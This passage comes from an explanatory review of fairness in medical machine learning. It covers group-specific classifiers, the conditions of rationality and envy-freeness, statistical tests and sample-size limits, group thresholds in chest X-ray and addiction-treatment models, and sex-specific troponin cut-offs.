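Ustun and colleagues subtract in the opposite order but still require the result to be at least zero, which contradicts the definitions they give in words. This section uses the order from *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022).

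*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of judging a classifier by what each group would prefer. The idea comes from the economics of fair division, where an allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Under "preferred treatment", each group gets at least as many positive decisions from its own classifier as it would from another group's. Under "preferred impact", each group gets at least as many positive decisions as it would from a classifier that satisfies a parity constraint.

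Counting positive decisions makes sense for loans, which applicants want, but less so for medical tests, because a classifier that tested everyone would score perfectly. Ustun and colleagues therefore count errors and compare each group's classifier with the pooled one.

The hospital in the running example can apply the same checks to its thresholds. Lowering B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the number of errors in B from 190 to 310 per 1,000 patients, so rationality fails for B, the group the change was meant to help. If a missed illness is three times as bad as a needless test, the change helps B, but A now envies B because the lower threshold would reduce harm in A too. The two conditions therefore give little support to separate thresholds when one calibrated score serves both groups and the harms are the same. They matter more for classifiers that rank patients differently.

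### Patients who withhold or misreport a trait

Suppose patients could withhold or misreport their sex or ethnicity. Those who withheld it would get the pooled classifier, and those who misreported it would get another group's. Suriyakumar and colleagues show that if rationality and envy-freeness both hold, patients get the lowest expected error rate by telling the truth. If rationality fails for a group, its members do better by withholding the trait, and if envy-freeness fails, they do better by misreporting it.

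In many hospitals this choice is hypothetical because the record already contains the trait, but patients do have it when they supply the information themselves, as when they answer the Denver HIV Risk Score's questions about sexual practices. Even when both conditions hold, a patient may have good reason to keep such a fact private, because the gain in accuracy may be too small to justify revealing it. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore treat the conditions as a minimum, not as proof of consent.

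### Growing and pruning a tree

With several sensitive attributes, a designer must decide which groups should have their own classifier. Splitting by sex alone could help women on average while harming older women, but splitting by every attribute could leave some groups with too few records. Ustun and colleagues search for a compromise with a tree:

1. The designer starts with one pooled classifier for everyone.
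2. The designer tries every way of splitting one of the current groups by one more attribute, and trains a classifier on each new group's records.
3. The designer keeps the split that seems least likely to violate either condition, saves the resulting tree and repeats the search until no split leaves enough records.
4. The designer tests every saved tree on records that played no part in training and discards those that fail.
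5. Among the trees that remain, the designer picks one by a chosen measure, such as the error rate of the worst-served group.

The result might be one classifier for all women, another for younger men and a third for older men. The tests still check the conditions for younger and older women separately, so a detectable loss for either group is found even if women as a whole gain.

In step 3, the designer estimates the risk of a violation by adding up the term 4 × exp(−nΔ²/2) for each comparison, where n is the number of records in the group and Δ is the group's gain on the training data. With 1,000 records, the term is about 0.03 for a gain of 10 percentage points. For a gain of 5 points, it is more than 1, which gives no assurance. A group with a quarter as many records needs twice the gain for the same assurance.

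Ustun and colleagues train linear classifiers by directly minimising the number of errors. Most training methods minimise a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, because it is easier to compute. With direct minimisation, a group's own classifier makes the fewest errors any linear classifier can make on that group's training records. Neither the pooled classifier nor another group's classifier can make fewer, so both conditions hold on the training data. Minimising a substitute loss does not guarantee this, because a few unusual records can pull the classifier away from the one with the fewest errors. Direct minimisation can be extremely slow in the worst case, though in the experiments it often took only minutes.

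### Tests that presume no harm

Ustun and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare two classifiers on a group's held-out records. The test ignores records that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. If the classifiers are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of the remaining records, so a very uneven split is evidence that one is better.

The test starts by assuming that the group's own classifier is at least as good as the alternative. The designer discards a tree only if there is strong evidence against this assumption. Data from a small group can rarely provide such evidence.

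Suppose four groups each have their own classifier. Testing each against the pooled classifier and the other groups' classifiers takes 4 + 12 = 16 comparisons. At an overall significance level of 10%, the standard correction for multiple tests sets the threshold for each comparison at 0.625%. Suppose also that one group has 50 held-out patients, and that its own classifier and the pooled one disagree about ten of them. If the pooled classifier is right about nine of the ten, the group's own classifier has an error rate 16 percentage points higher. The probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 1.1%, which is above the threshold, so the tree passes. It would fail only if the pooled classifier were right about all ten. If the two classifiers disagreed about seven patients or fewer, the tree could not fail.

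Ustun and colleagues defend this optimism by noting that the conditions already hold on the training data. But direct minimisation guarantees this even when a classifier has learned only chance patterns, so it is weak evidence that the conditions will hold for new patients. Ustun and colleagues also mention the opposite test, in which the designer splits a group only if there is enough evidence that splitting helps. That seems the better default for a hospital that wants to avoid harm, although it would deny some small groups a classifier that is better for them.

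### How many records a guarantee needs

Ustun and colleagues also derived a number of records that is enough to guarantee both conditions without a held-out test. If the designer chooses among M classifiers for each of k groups, and each group's smallest gain on the training data is ε, both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ when every group has at least

[64 ln M + 4 ln(2k²/δ)] / ε²

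records. With 1,000 possible classifiers, four groups, a 5% chance of failure and a gain of 5 percentage points, this comes to about 187,000 records per group. Few medical datasets are that large.

The constants are much larger than they need to be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, lowers the sufficient number to 2 ln(2Mk/δ) / ε², or about 9,600 records per group. If the designer instead measures the 5-point gain on held-out records, the number of possible classifiers no longer matters, and about 4,600 per group are enough for the 16 comparisons by the same inequality. This is still demanding, but a large hospital network could meet it for broad groups.

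Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, asked when any test at all could confirm that every group gains. They start from the opposite assumption, that at least one group loses, and require evidence of a gain of at least ε in every group. Such a test can go wrong by confirming a gain when some group loses, or by failing to confirm a real one. For d groups of m people each, they derived a limit that applies to every possible test:

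1 − (1 + 4ε²)<sup>m/2</sup> / √d.

For some populations, the probabilities of the two mistakes add up to at least this much. The paper applies the limit to their average, but a coin toss keeps the average at 50%, so values above 50% make sense only for the sum.

With 50,000 people and a required gain of 1 percentage point, four yes-or-no attributes create 16 groups, and the limit is 0.53. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider anything above 0.5 unreliable, so they allow at most three attributes. Even with a record for each of 8 billion people, the limit rises from 0.13 with 18 attributes to 0.97 with 19, which is barely better than tossing a coin. These are worst cases, and an auditor who knows more about the population may do better.

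In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to groups of different sizes and to predictions of quantities as well as classes. They found real datasets in which no test could establish whether each group gained. A hospital with such data can train separate classifiers, but it can't promise on statistical grounds that every group will benefit.

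### Results on five datasets

Ustun and colleagues tested their method on two medical datasets, one for sleep apnea and one for lung cancer, and on three about income or rearrest. They first balanced the number of people with and without the outcome within each group, so the accuracy figures do not apply directly to a clinic. The gains and gaps below are in percentage points of accuracy on test data. The gap is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups, and a negative change means the gap is smaller than with the pooled classifier.

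| Prediction task | Records | Groups | Classifiers used | Violations found | Largest gain for a group | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 3,016 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 30.8 | −6.8 |
| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| High income | 49,440 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 10.0 | +1.9 |
| Rearrest | 7,168 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | −2.6 |
| Violent rearrest | 10,960 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 14.4 | −8.4 |

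The method produced no detectable violation on any dataset. Training an ordinary logistic regression for each group produced three violations on the rearrest data and one each on the income and lung cancer data.

The lung cancer result is more convincing than the sleep apnea result. A quarter of the lung cancer records were used for testing, an average of about 3,900 people per group, which is enough to reveal a modest loss. The sleep apnea groups averaged only about 126 test records each, so a real loss could easily have gone undetected. The 30.8-point gain is also the largest among the six groups, and the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

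Overall accuracy varied little between methods on most of the data, while some small groups saw larger changes.

### Clinical models that use group attributes

Many clinical models take sex, age or ethnicity as inputs to a single model for all patients. These inputs can make predictions less accurate for some groups, although developers often assume that the extra information can only help. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that screens for sleep apnea. Adding sex and age band as inputs reduced the error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4% overall, and from 38.1% to 26.8% among women under 30. But the error rate rose from 23.9% to 26.7% among men under 30, and from 19.3% to 21.9% among women over 60.

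Such a model typically adds one fixed amount to the score for being female and another for being young. If young women have a lower risk than those two amounts together imply, the model will overestimate their risk, even if it is accurate for women and young people in general. Giving each combination of sex and age its own fixed amount removes this problem. The increases in this example also amount to only one or two of the 49 young men and about three of the 123 older women.

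The researchers then compared several kinds of model on six clinical datasets. The table shows how much logistic regression improved when it used group membership. Figures are reductions in test error, in percentage points, so a negative figure means more errors. The groups combine age and sex, except in the last row, where they combine age and HIV status.

| Data | Patients | One model, own fixed amount per group: everyone | One model: worst-affected group | Separate models: everyone | Separate models: worst-affected group |
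|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | −0.7 | −7.8 | +7.0 | −7.8 |
| Cardiology (eICU) | 1,341 | −0.4 | −3.1 | −0.9 | −8.6 |
| Cardiology (MIMIC) | 5,289 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | −1.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 | −8.4 |
| Mortality | 25,366 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +3.2 | −0.6 |
| SAPS | 7,797 | 0.0 | −12.2 | +0.4 | −23.3 |

Separate models improved overall accuracy on five of the six datasets, but on most of them at least one group did worse. The two largest losses in the table are in the SAPS data, which suggests that a group making up a small part of a dataset can do worse even when the dataset is large. The heart disease figures mean very little, because the test data included only about 36 patients and the worst result corresponds to roughly one patient.

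Suriyakumar and colleagues also counted statistically significant violations for the most common design, logistic regression with a fixed amount for each attribute. At least one group had a violation on four of the six datasets when they measured errors, and on five when they measured ranking or calibration. The exact counts are doubtful, because the table of results lists six gains and four violations for the sleep apnea dataset, which has only six groups. The general finding is better supported by the losses above, and no design avoided violations on every dataset.

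In a study of 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, a model that used sex and race to predict death had a lower overall error rate than one that used neither. But using sex and race raised the error rate by 2.7 percentage points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men of other races (neither Black nor white). The error rate for men in this last group would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race.

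The simplest remedy is to give each group the available model that works best for it. Both groups of men could go back to the model without sex and race, which would remove the violation. Compared with that model, separate models had an error rate 15.6 points lower for Black men and 33.1 points lower for Black women. For white men, the shared model with sex and race remained the best choice. The test data contained only about 400 patients across six groups, so the large gains are uncertain. Choosing the best of three models on the same records used to measure their accuracy also makes the chosen model look more accurate than it is, so a hospital should confirm the choice on new patients.

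### When nobody has recorded the attribute

All of this requires knowing each patient's group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* describes a method that learns groups from the data instead. A small neural network sorts people into two or more groups using their other features, and each group gets a logistic regression. Training adjusts the network and the classifiers together so that, within each group, its own classifier outperforms the pooled classifier and the other groups' classifiers by as much as possible. Because the network otherwise tended to put most people into one group, training also penalizes uneven group sizes.

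The experiments used income, rearrest, credit and marketing data, but no medical data. On a German credit dataset, using two learned groups gave an accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 70.7% for a pooled classifier and 65.9% for separate classifiers for men and women. Some of the gain probably comes from the network, which lets the system fit more complex patterns than a single logistic regression can. A fairer comparison would give the pooled classifier the same flexibility.

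The method's guarantees also apply only to the groups it has learned. In the rearrest data, it learned two groups. One contained a particularly high share of non-white men under 45, but neither matched a recorded group. Older women, for example, could be split between the two and lose accuracy in both, even if each learned group gains on average. A hospital that wants to rule this out still needs to know the age and sex of the patients in its test data.

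### Separate classifiers for medical images

If a neural network learned its image features from all groups together, those features may not separate the groups clearly enough for group-specific classifiers to treat them differently. Adding such classifiers helped on the eye scans described earlier but not on the skin images.

Tan and colleagues therefore also train the features to differ by group. Their method makes features similar for images from patients with the same group and diagnosis, and dissimilar for other images. Each group then gets its own classifier that uses these features. Before using a group's classifier, the designer compares it with the pooled model on a separate set of validation images, and keeps the pooled model for that group if the new classifier does worse.

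On average over three runs, the new method did at least as well as the pooled model on all three medical datasets, both overall and in the worst-served group. On the skin images with patients grouped by age, the chance of ranking a patient with the condition above one without it rose from 75.1% to 76.0% in the worst-served group. For eye scans grouped by sex, however, the worst-served group did better when the groups' classifiers used shared features (84.2%) than with the new method (81.2%).

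The fallback protects patients only if the validation images resemble those the model is later used on. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail, for instance, if a hospital with different patients adopts the model.

One version of the method also tries to narrow the gap between groups, which can conflict with beneficence. In one run on the eye scans, it gave the second group the pooled model, which scored 82.0%, although the new model scored 83.1% for that group. The gap shrank from 0.95 points to 0.15. The result counts as harmless because no group did worse than with the pooled model, but the method denied the second group a better model to narrow the gap.

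### Individual losses and wider gaps

Ustun and colleagues write that if both conditions hold, a majority of each group would prefer its assigned classifier. This is only loosely true. Suppose the pooled classifier is wrong about 200 of 1,000 women and the separate one about 180. The separate classifier might correct 60 errors and introduce 40. Rationality holds, but 40 women get wrong decisions they would have avoided under the pooled classifier, and the other 900 are unaffected. A woman who doesn't know how she will be affected has reason to choose the separate classifier, but it may still harm her.

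*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* measures how often people get a wrong prediction from their own group's classifier when another available classifier would have been right. With two learned groups, this happened to about 13% of people in the rearrest data and 2% in the marketing data. Zafar and colleagues recognised the problem and left guarantees for individuals to later work. Such guarantees would be very hard to provide, because almost any change to an imperfect classifier makes it wrong about someone it used to get right.

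Rationality is also easy to satisfy when the pooled classifier is poor. In the invented example at the start of this section, the pooled classifier misclassified 67% of group B, so a classifier that misclassified 60% would satisfy the condition. Envy-freeness would not rule out that classifier if A's classifier were just as bad for B. Monteiro Paes and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which compares two models and so cannot be used to detect that both perform badly for a group. A hospital therefore needs to check each group's error rate as well as its gain.

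Accuracy also doesn't capture everything that matters to patients and doctors. Cornelis and colleagues proved that using personal attributes can leave a model's accuracy unchanged in every group while making its decisions easier to explain in some groups and harder in others. They describe a pneumonia model that already predicts perfectly from X-ray findings. Adding a white blood cell count doesn't change its accuracy, but an explanation of its decisions may now attribute them partly to the X-ray findings and partly to the cell count, making it harder for a doctor to tell what they depend on.

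Finally, both conditions allow the gap between groups to grow. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5% in one group and from 30% to 29% in another, both gain, but the gap widens from 20 points to 24. When Ustun and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each sleep apnea group, they found no violations, but the largest gap in accuracy grew by 12.5 points. They accept such increases as long as no group loses. This is easy to defend for a diagnosis, since the alternative is levelling down, which makes the classifier less accurate for one group without helping another.

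The defence is weaker when treatment places are limited. If a new classifier finds more of the patients in one group who need a place, fewer members of the other group could get treatment even if that group's error rate stayed the same, and this loss would not violate either condition.

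## Group-specific thresholds in medical machine learning

When a hospital finds that a model misses more illness in one group than in another, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the model ranks one group's patients poorly by risk, the hospital needs better data or a better model. If it ranks both groups equally well, the gap comes from the threshold, and changing one group's threshold can close it without retraining. Researchers have recently tested which cause is more common in medical models, and a few have measured the effects of changing the threshold.

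### Ranking and the threshold

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the ranking measure used above, the chance that a patient with the illness scores higher than one without it. The curve plots a group's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every threshold. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In the running example, group A has 530 ill and 470 healthy patients, which makes 249,100 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The ill patient scores higher in 208,050 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.80 for group B. The model therefore ranks patients almost equally well within each group, but at a shared threshold of 0.5 it detects 84.9% of the ill patients in A and 51.7% of those in B.

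Changing a group's threshold moves the group along its ROC curve but does not change the curve. If two groups have the same curve, suitable thresholds can give them the same sensitivity and false positive rate. Equal AUROCs do not prove that the curves are the same, because two different curves that cross can have the same area beneath them.

### Where the differences arise in medical images

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compares patient groups across 133 models, using 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Of the models, 117 each detect one of 13 findings in chest X-rays, such as pneumonia. Eight classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, and eight detect glaucoma in eye images. Each model feeds features from a publicly available neural network into a logistic regression. Each uses the same threshold for all patients,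 set to detect 80% of positive images in a validation sample.

For each model, the researchers measured the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest values. Chance alone makes this difference greater than zero, so they estimated how large it would be if the groups were equal by redrawing the test patients at random 1,000 times. They kept each patient's images together because X-rays of the same person tend to resemble each other. When they shuffled race at random among patients, a test that treated every image as independent found a significant difference in false positive rates 52% of the time, while the test that resampled patients found one about 5% of the time, the expected rate.

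Two of the hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and Stanford Hospital in California, recorded race. The table shows the race differences for the 117 chest X-ray models.

| | Beth Israel Deaconess | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median difference in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median difference expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
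| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false positive rate (percentage points) | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Median difference expected by chance (percentage points) | 3.8 | 2.9 |

In the median model at Beth Israel, the false positive rate was 12 percentage points higher for the racial group with the highest rate than for the group with the lowest. At Stanford, the difference was 6 percentage points.

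A group with fewer false positives was not necessarily better served, because the models often missed more of its findings. At Beth Israel, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with 29 expected if the two rates were unrelated. At Stanford, this happened in 48 models, compared with 39 expected. Among Beth Israel patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for white patients, but the models detected only 50% of findings in the first group and 70% in the second. The evidence on missed findings is weaker than the evidence on false positives, because no race difference in sensitivity was significant at either hospital. It rests on a pattern across many models, all tested on the same patients.

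*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a similar trade-off in a model trained on images and text. The model tended to classify fewer healthy people as ill in patient groups where it classified more ill people as healthy.

The choice of neural network did not change the main result. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more networks, some of them on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, and added one with random weights. They built 299 models on these networks. None had a significant race difference in AUROC within a hospital, but 259 had a significant difference in false positive rates at Beth Israel and 140 did at Stanford. Balancing the training data did not narrow the gap. The median difference in false positive rates within hospitals was 9.6 percentage points with balanced data and 8.9 without.

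### What the comparison leaves open

The test for differences in ranking could easily have missed a moderate loss for a small group, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models rank all racial groups equally well. In the typical Beth Israel model, the AUROC difference had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, even before correcting for the number of models. To check how often their test would detect a real loss, the researchers added random noise to one group's scores. The test detected the loss 64% of the time when the noise produced a median AUROC difference of 0.078, and 25% of the time when the median difference was 0.042.

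When the researchers pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models did have a significant race difference in AUROC. They point out that the hospitals had different racial mixes, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races. For example, all the Hispanic or Latino patients in the test data came from Beth Israel. Sample size probably matters too, because the median difference was about the same at Beth Israel (0.060) as in the pooled data (0.059), but the pooled data included more patients.

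Some differences extended to how well the models ranked patients, which new thresholds cannot change. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models. It also differed by type of insurance in 59 models, but none of these differences remained significant when the researchers compared patients of similar ages. AUROC differed significantly by sex in only one of five datasets, mostly for models that detect an enlarged heart. For skin and eye images, no difference by skin type, race or ethnicity was significant on any measure, but these results are less informative because the groups were small.

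Models for other tasks may also rank patients from one racial group less accurately. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts deaths in a US intensive care unit. Its AUROC was 0.89 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients, a statistically significant difference.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test any method of changing thresholds. Their results also do not show that a hospital should close the gap, because even a calibrated score can produce one. The study compared ranking and error rates but not calibration, so it cannot distinguish a model that overestimates risk in one group, which needs recalibration, from a model that correctly gives more of that group's patients a borderline score, which may need no change.

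### Changing the thresholds for chest X-rays

Much of the concern about chest X-ray models goes back to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They found that models more often declared ill patients healthy (underdiagnosis) if the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes.

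Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view rather than for each race. The beam passes through the patient from back to front in one view and from front to back in the other, which staff often use for patients who are too ill to stand. Suppose a model tends to give lower scores to one view, and one racial group has a larger share of its X-rays taken that way. A shared threshold will then miss more illness in that group. Separate thresholds for each view remove this part of the gap. The hospital can apply them without knowing a patient's race, and two patients with the same view and score get the same decision.

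This method can remove only the part of the gap that comes from the X-ray view. In the models Lotfinia and colleagues tested, much of the gap seems to have other causes. Within hospitals, the average race difference in false positive rates was significant in 114 of the 117 models. It was still significant in 102 models when the researchers compared only X-rays with the same view, and in 88 when they also compared only patients in the same age band. This decline may partly reflect the smaller samples.

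Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024), in *FairREAD*, used thresholds that depend on a patient's group. They trained models to detect four conditions, using Stanford's public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They divided patients into eight groups by sex, race (white or not) and age (under 60 or not). They also left out some of the training images to increase the differences between the groups' base rates.

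The method removes information about sex, race and age from the image features and then adds the recorded attributes back in a controlled way. Each group gets the threshold that brings its sensitivity as close as possible to its specificity, the share of people without the condition who get a negative decision. In the running example, the thresholds would be 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. The rule does not depend on how bad each kind of error is.

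The table gives averages over the four conditions. The gap is the largest difference in sensitivity or false positive rate between any two groups.

| Model | Threshold | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairREAD | 0.5 for everyone | 87.1% | 37.7 |
| FairREAD | One for each group | 73.6% | 12.9 |
| Ordinary model | One for each group | 74.4% | 16.8 |

Accuracy was 13.5 percentage points lower with group thresholds than with a shared threshold of 0.5, but this comparison is misleading. The 0.5 threshold was so high that the model classified almost every image as healthy, which is accurate when few patients have the condition but useless for finding them. The group thresholds were also both lower than 0.5 and different from one another. To isolate the effect of separate thresholds, Gao and colleagues would have had to include a lower threshold shared by all patients.

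Both models had group thresholds, so comparing the new model with the ordinary one isolates the effect of the new training method. The new method narrowed the gap by about four points at almost the same accuracy, and raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.839. The improvement varied by condition, and the gap hardly changed for fluid around the lungs. The results include the gap but not each group's error rates, so it is unclear whether any group did worse.

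### Predicting who will stay in addiction treatment

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for each group in a study of opioid addiction treatment. These rates show how closing a gap can hurt the group with the more sensitive rule. The researchers used records of 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes in the United States that ended between 2015 and 2019. They trained four kinds of model to predict whether a patient would drop out early and whether treatment would last more than 180 days. Clinics could use such predictions to decide who gets extra support, such as counselling or appointment reminders.

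The models ranked patients only moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.69, and their AUROCs differed little between racial groups. For early dropout, the best model had an AUROC of 0.69 for white patients and 0.67 for Black patients. But at a shared threshold, the groups' error rates differed greatly. Wang and colleagues then chose separate thresholds to make the groups' sensitivities and false positive rates more similar. The table shows the results for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

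| Prediction | Measure | White: shared | White: separate | Black: shared | Black: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early dropout | Sensitivity | 53.5% | 62.1% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| Early dropout | False positive rate | 28.4% | 36.5% | 53.7% | 39.6% |
| More than 180 days | Sensitivity | 27.7% | 65.3% | 50.3% | 66.2% |
| More than 180 days | False positive rate | 11.1% | 40.4% | 25.0% | 41.7% |

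Separate thresholds barely changed overall accuracy in predicting early dropout, from 62.3% to 62.4%, but they had opposite effects on the two groups. In these data, 60% of Black patients and 53% of white patients dropped out early. Per 1,000 Black patients, the separate thresholds flagged about 88 fewer people who went on to drop out and about 56 fewer who did not. Per 1,000 white patients, they flagged about 45 more who dropped out and 38 more who did not. If missing a dropout and offering support needlessly are equally bad, decisions got worse for Black patients and slightly better for white patients. If missing a dropout is worse, as seems likely, the loss for Black patients is greater.

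For treatment lasting more than 180 days, the separate thresholds raised the false positive rate for both races. A false positive is someone who is predicted to stay but leaves within 180 days, and so could miss out on support. The rates also rose with the other three kinds of model, although by only about one percentage point for the neural network. The random forest's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.8%.

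Equal error rates did not require such a large increase. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that builds the constraint into training. It brought the random forest's false positive rates to 13.3% for white patients and 13.6% for Black patients, with sensitivities of 31.3% and 31.9% and an accuracy of 65.4%. Since the models rank patients about equally well in both groups, good thresholds should come close to this result. The problem was therefore probably how the software chose the thresholds. A clinic that uses such software should check each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.

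Separate thresholds also did little for the neural network. For early dropout, they reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients only from 28 to 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the thresholds. This explanation seems incomplete, because a threshold can be set at 0.98 as easily as at 0.5 unless many patients have the same score.

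Equalising error rates across age groups reduced accuracy the most. For a logistic regression model predicting whether treatment would last more than 180 days, separate thresholds by age lowered accuracy from 64% to 57%.

### Separate models for men and women

Wang and colleagues did not train a separate model for each racial group, partly because people do not fall neatly into one racial or ethnic category. Medical records usually divide patients more simply by sex. In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, Markus tested whether separate models for men and women would be better or fairer than common models that could use sex as an input. She used Dutch primary care records to predict dementia within five years among 30,985 people aged 55 to 84, and readmission within 30 days among 44,938 hospital patients. The table shows each model's AUROC on test data.

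| Prediction and method | Everyone: common | Everyone: separate | Men: common | Men: separate | Women: common | Women: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.837 |
| Dementia, boosted trees | 0.833 | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.828 |
| Readmission, logistic regression | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.616 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
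| Readmission, boosted trees | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.628 |

Separate models brought no overall gain with either method. The largest losses were for dementia, which only 2.3% of the patients developed. After a quarter of the records were set aside for testing, each sex's model had fewer than 300 dementia cases to train on. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

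The separate boosted-tree models for dementia had an AUROC of 0.814 for men and 0.828 for women, but 0.808 for everyone together. The overall AUROC also depends on how men's scores rank against women's, and two separately trained models can put their scores on slightly different scales. If they do, a clinic that applied one threshold to both models could treat men and women with the same risk differently.

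Markus also found that the differences between the sexes in sensitivity and false positive rates were larger with separate models, especially for dementia. A larger gap could be acceptable if each group got better predictions, as the conditions of rationality and envy-freeness allow, but the separate models did not provide that benefit.

### Using the thresholds at another hospital

Few studies have tested whether group thresholds chosen at one hospital work at another. Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They took models trained at Stanford, with group thresholds fitted to the same training data, and tested them on X-rays from Beth Israel. The gap is again the largest percentage-point difference in sensitivity or false positive rate between any two of the eight groups.

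| Condition | Model | Gap: Stanford | Gap: Beth Israel | AUROC: Stanford | AUROC: Beth Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Ordinary | 17.6 | 47.1 | 0.853 | 0.787 |
| Enlarged heart | FairREAD | 11.3 | 37.8 | 0.880 | 0.790 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Ordinary | 7.9 | 30.4 | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| Fluid around the lungs | FairREAD | 7.7 | 16.6 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that FairREAD still had a smaller gap than the ordinary model, but all four gaps were at least twice as large at the new hospital. For fluid around the lungs, the gaps were larger even though the models ranked patients slightly better there overall, so a good AUROC at a new hospital does not guarantee that the old thresholds will work there.

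The thresholds may not explain the whole increase. Differences in AUROC between the groups also grew for fluid around the lungs, so the models ranked patients less accurately in some groups than in others. Chance also tends to widen the largest gap among eight groups when some are small, as they were at Beth Israel. Without a test of a single shared threshold at Beth Israel, we cannot tell whether Stanford's group thresholds were better or worse than a shared one.

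Lotfinia and colleagues found that the typical race difference in false positive rates was about twice as large at Beth Israel as at Stanford, though they compared four racial groups at the first and three at the second. Thresholds that removed the difference at one hospital could leave a gap at the other or reverse it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that models for X-ray, skin and eye images that were corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

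Choosing a threshold takes less data than training a model, but it still takes a lot. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly 250 patients with the condition in each group, or about 5,000 patients per group if 5% have the condition. Even large datasets can include far fewer patients than this from small groups. The Stanford data that Gao and colleagues prepared had only 31 samples from Native American patients, four of them in the test set, which is one reason the researchers divided patients into just two groups, white and non-white.

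## Clinical cut-offs that already depend on sex or ethnicity

Hospitals used different cut-offs for different groups of patients long before anyone proposed doing so with machine learning. A blood test for suspected heart attacks often has a lower cut-off for women than for men, and US guidance recommends diabetes screening at a lower body mass index for Asian Americans. Until 2021, the standard US formula for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result. Each practice had a different medical reason, and the evidence that patients benefited also differs.

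### Troponin limits for women and men

Troponin is a protein that injured heart cells release into the blood. To diagnose a heart attack, doctors look for a troponin level that rises or falls and exceeds a limit at least once, together with other evidence such as chest pain or a changed electrocardiogram. The limit is the 99th percentile of a healthy reference population, so only 1 in 100 healthy people exceed it. For one Abbott test for troponin I, the limit is 26 nanograms per litre (ng/L) for men and women together, 16 for women and 34 for men. Men tend to have larger hearts with more muscle, which probably explains part of the difference.

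The troponin limit comes from healthy people because doctors cannot establish who has had a heart attack without using troponin. Researchers therefore cannot choose a limit by checking how often it gives the right diagnosis, as Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*. The 2018 edition of this international definition recommended separate limits for women and men. The 2026 edition makes them part of the definition of heart injury because a shared limit leads doctors to miss injury in women.

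Separate limits give healthy women and healthy men the same false positive rate, 1%. Fewer than 1% of healthy women and more than 1% of healthy men exceed a shared limit. But an unusual level is not necessarily dangerous, so a hospital also needs to know whether women with levels between 16 and 26 ng/L are at enough risk to benefit from treatment.

### More diagnoses, but no clear gain after a year

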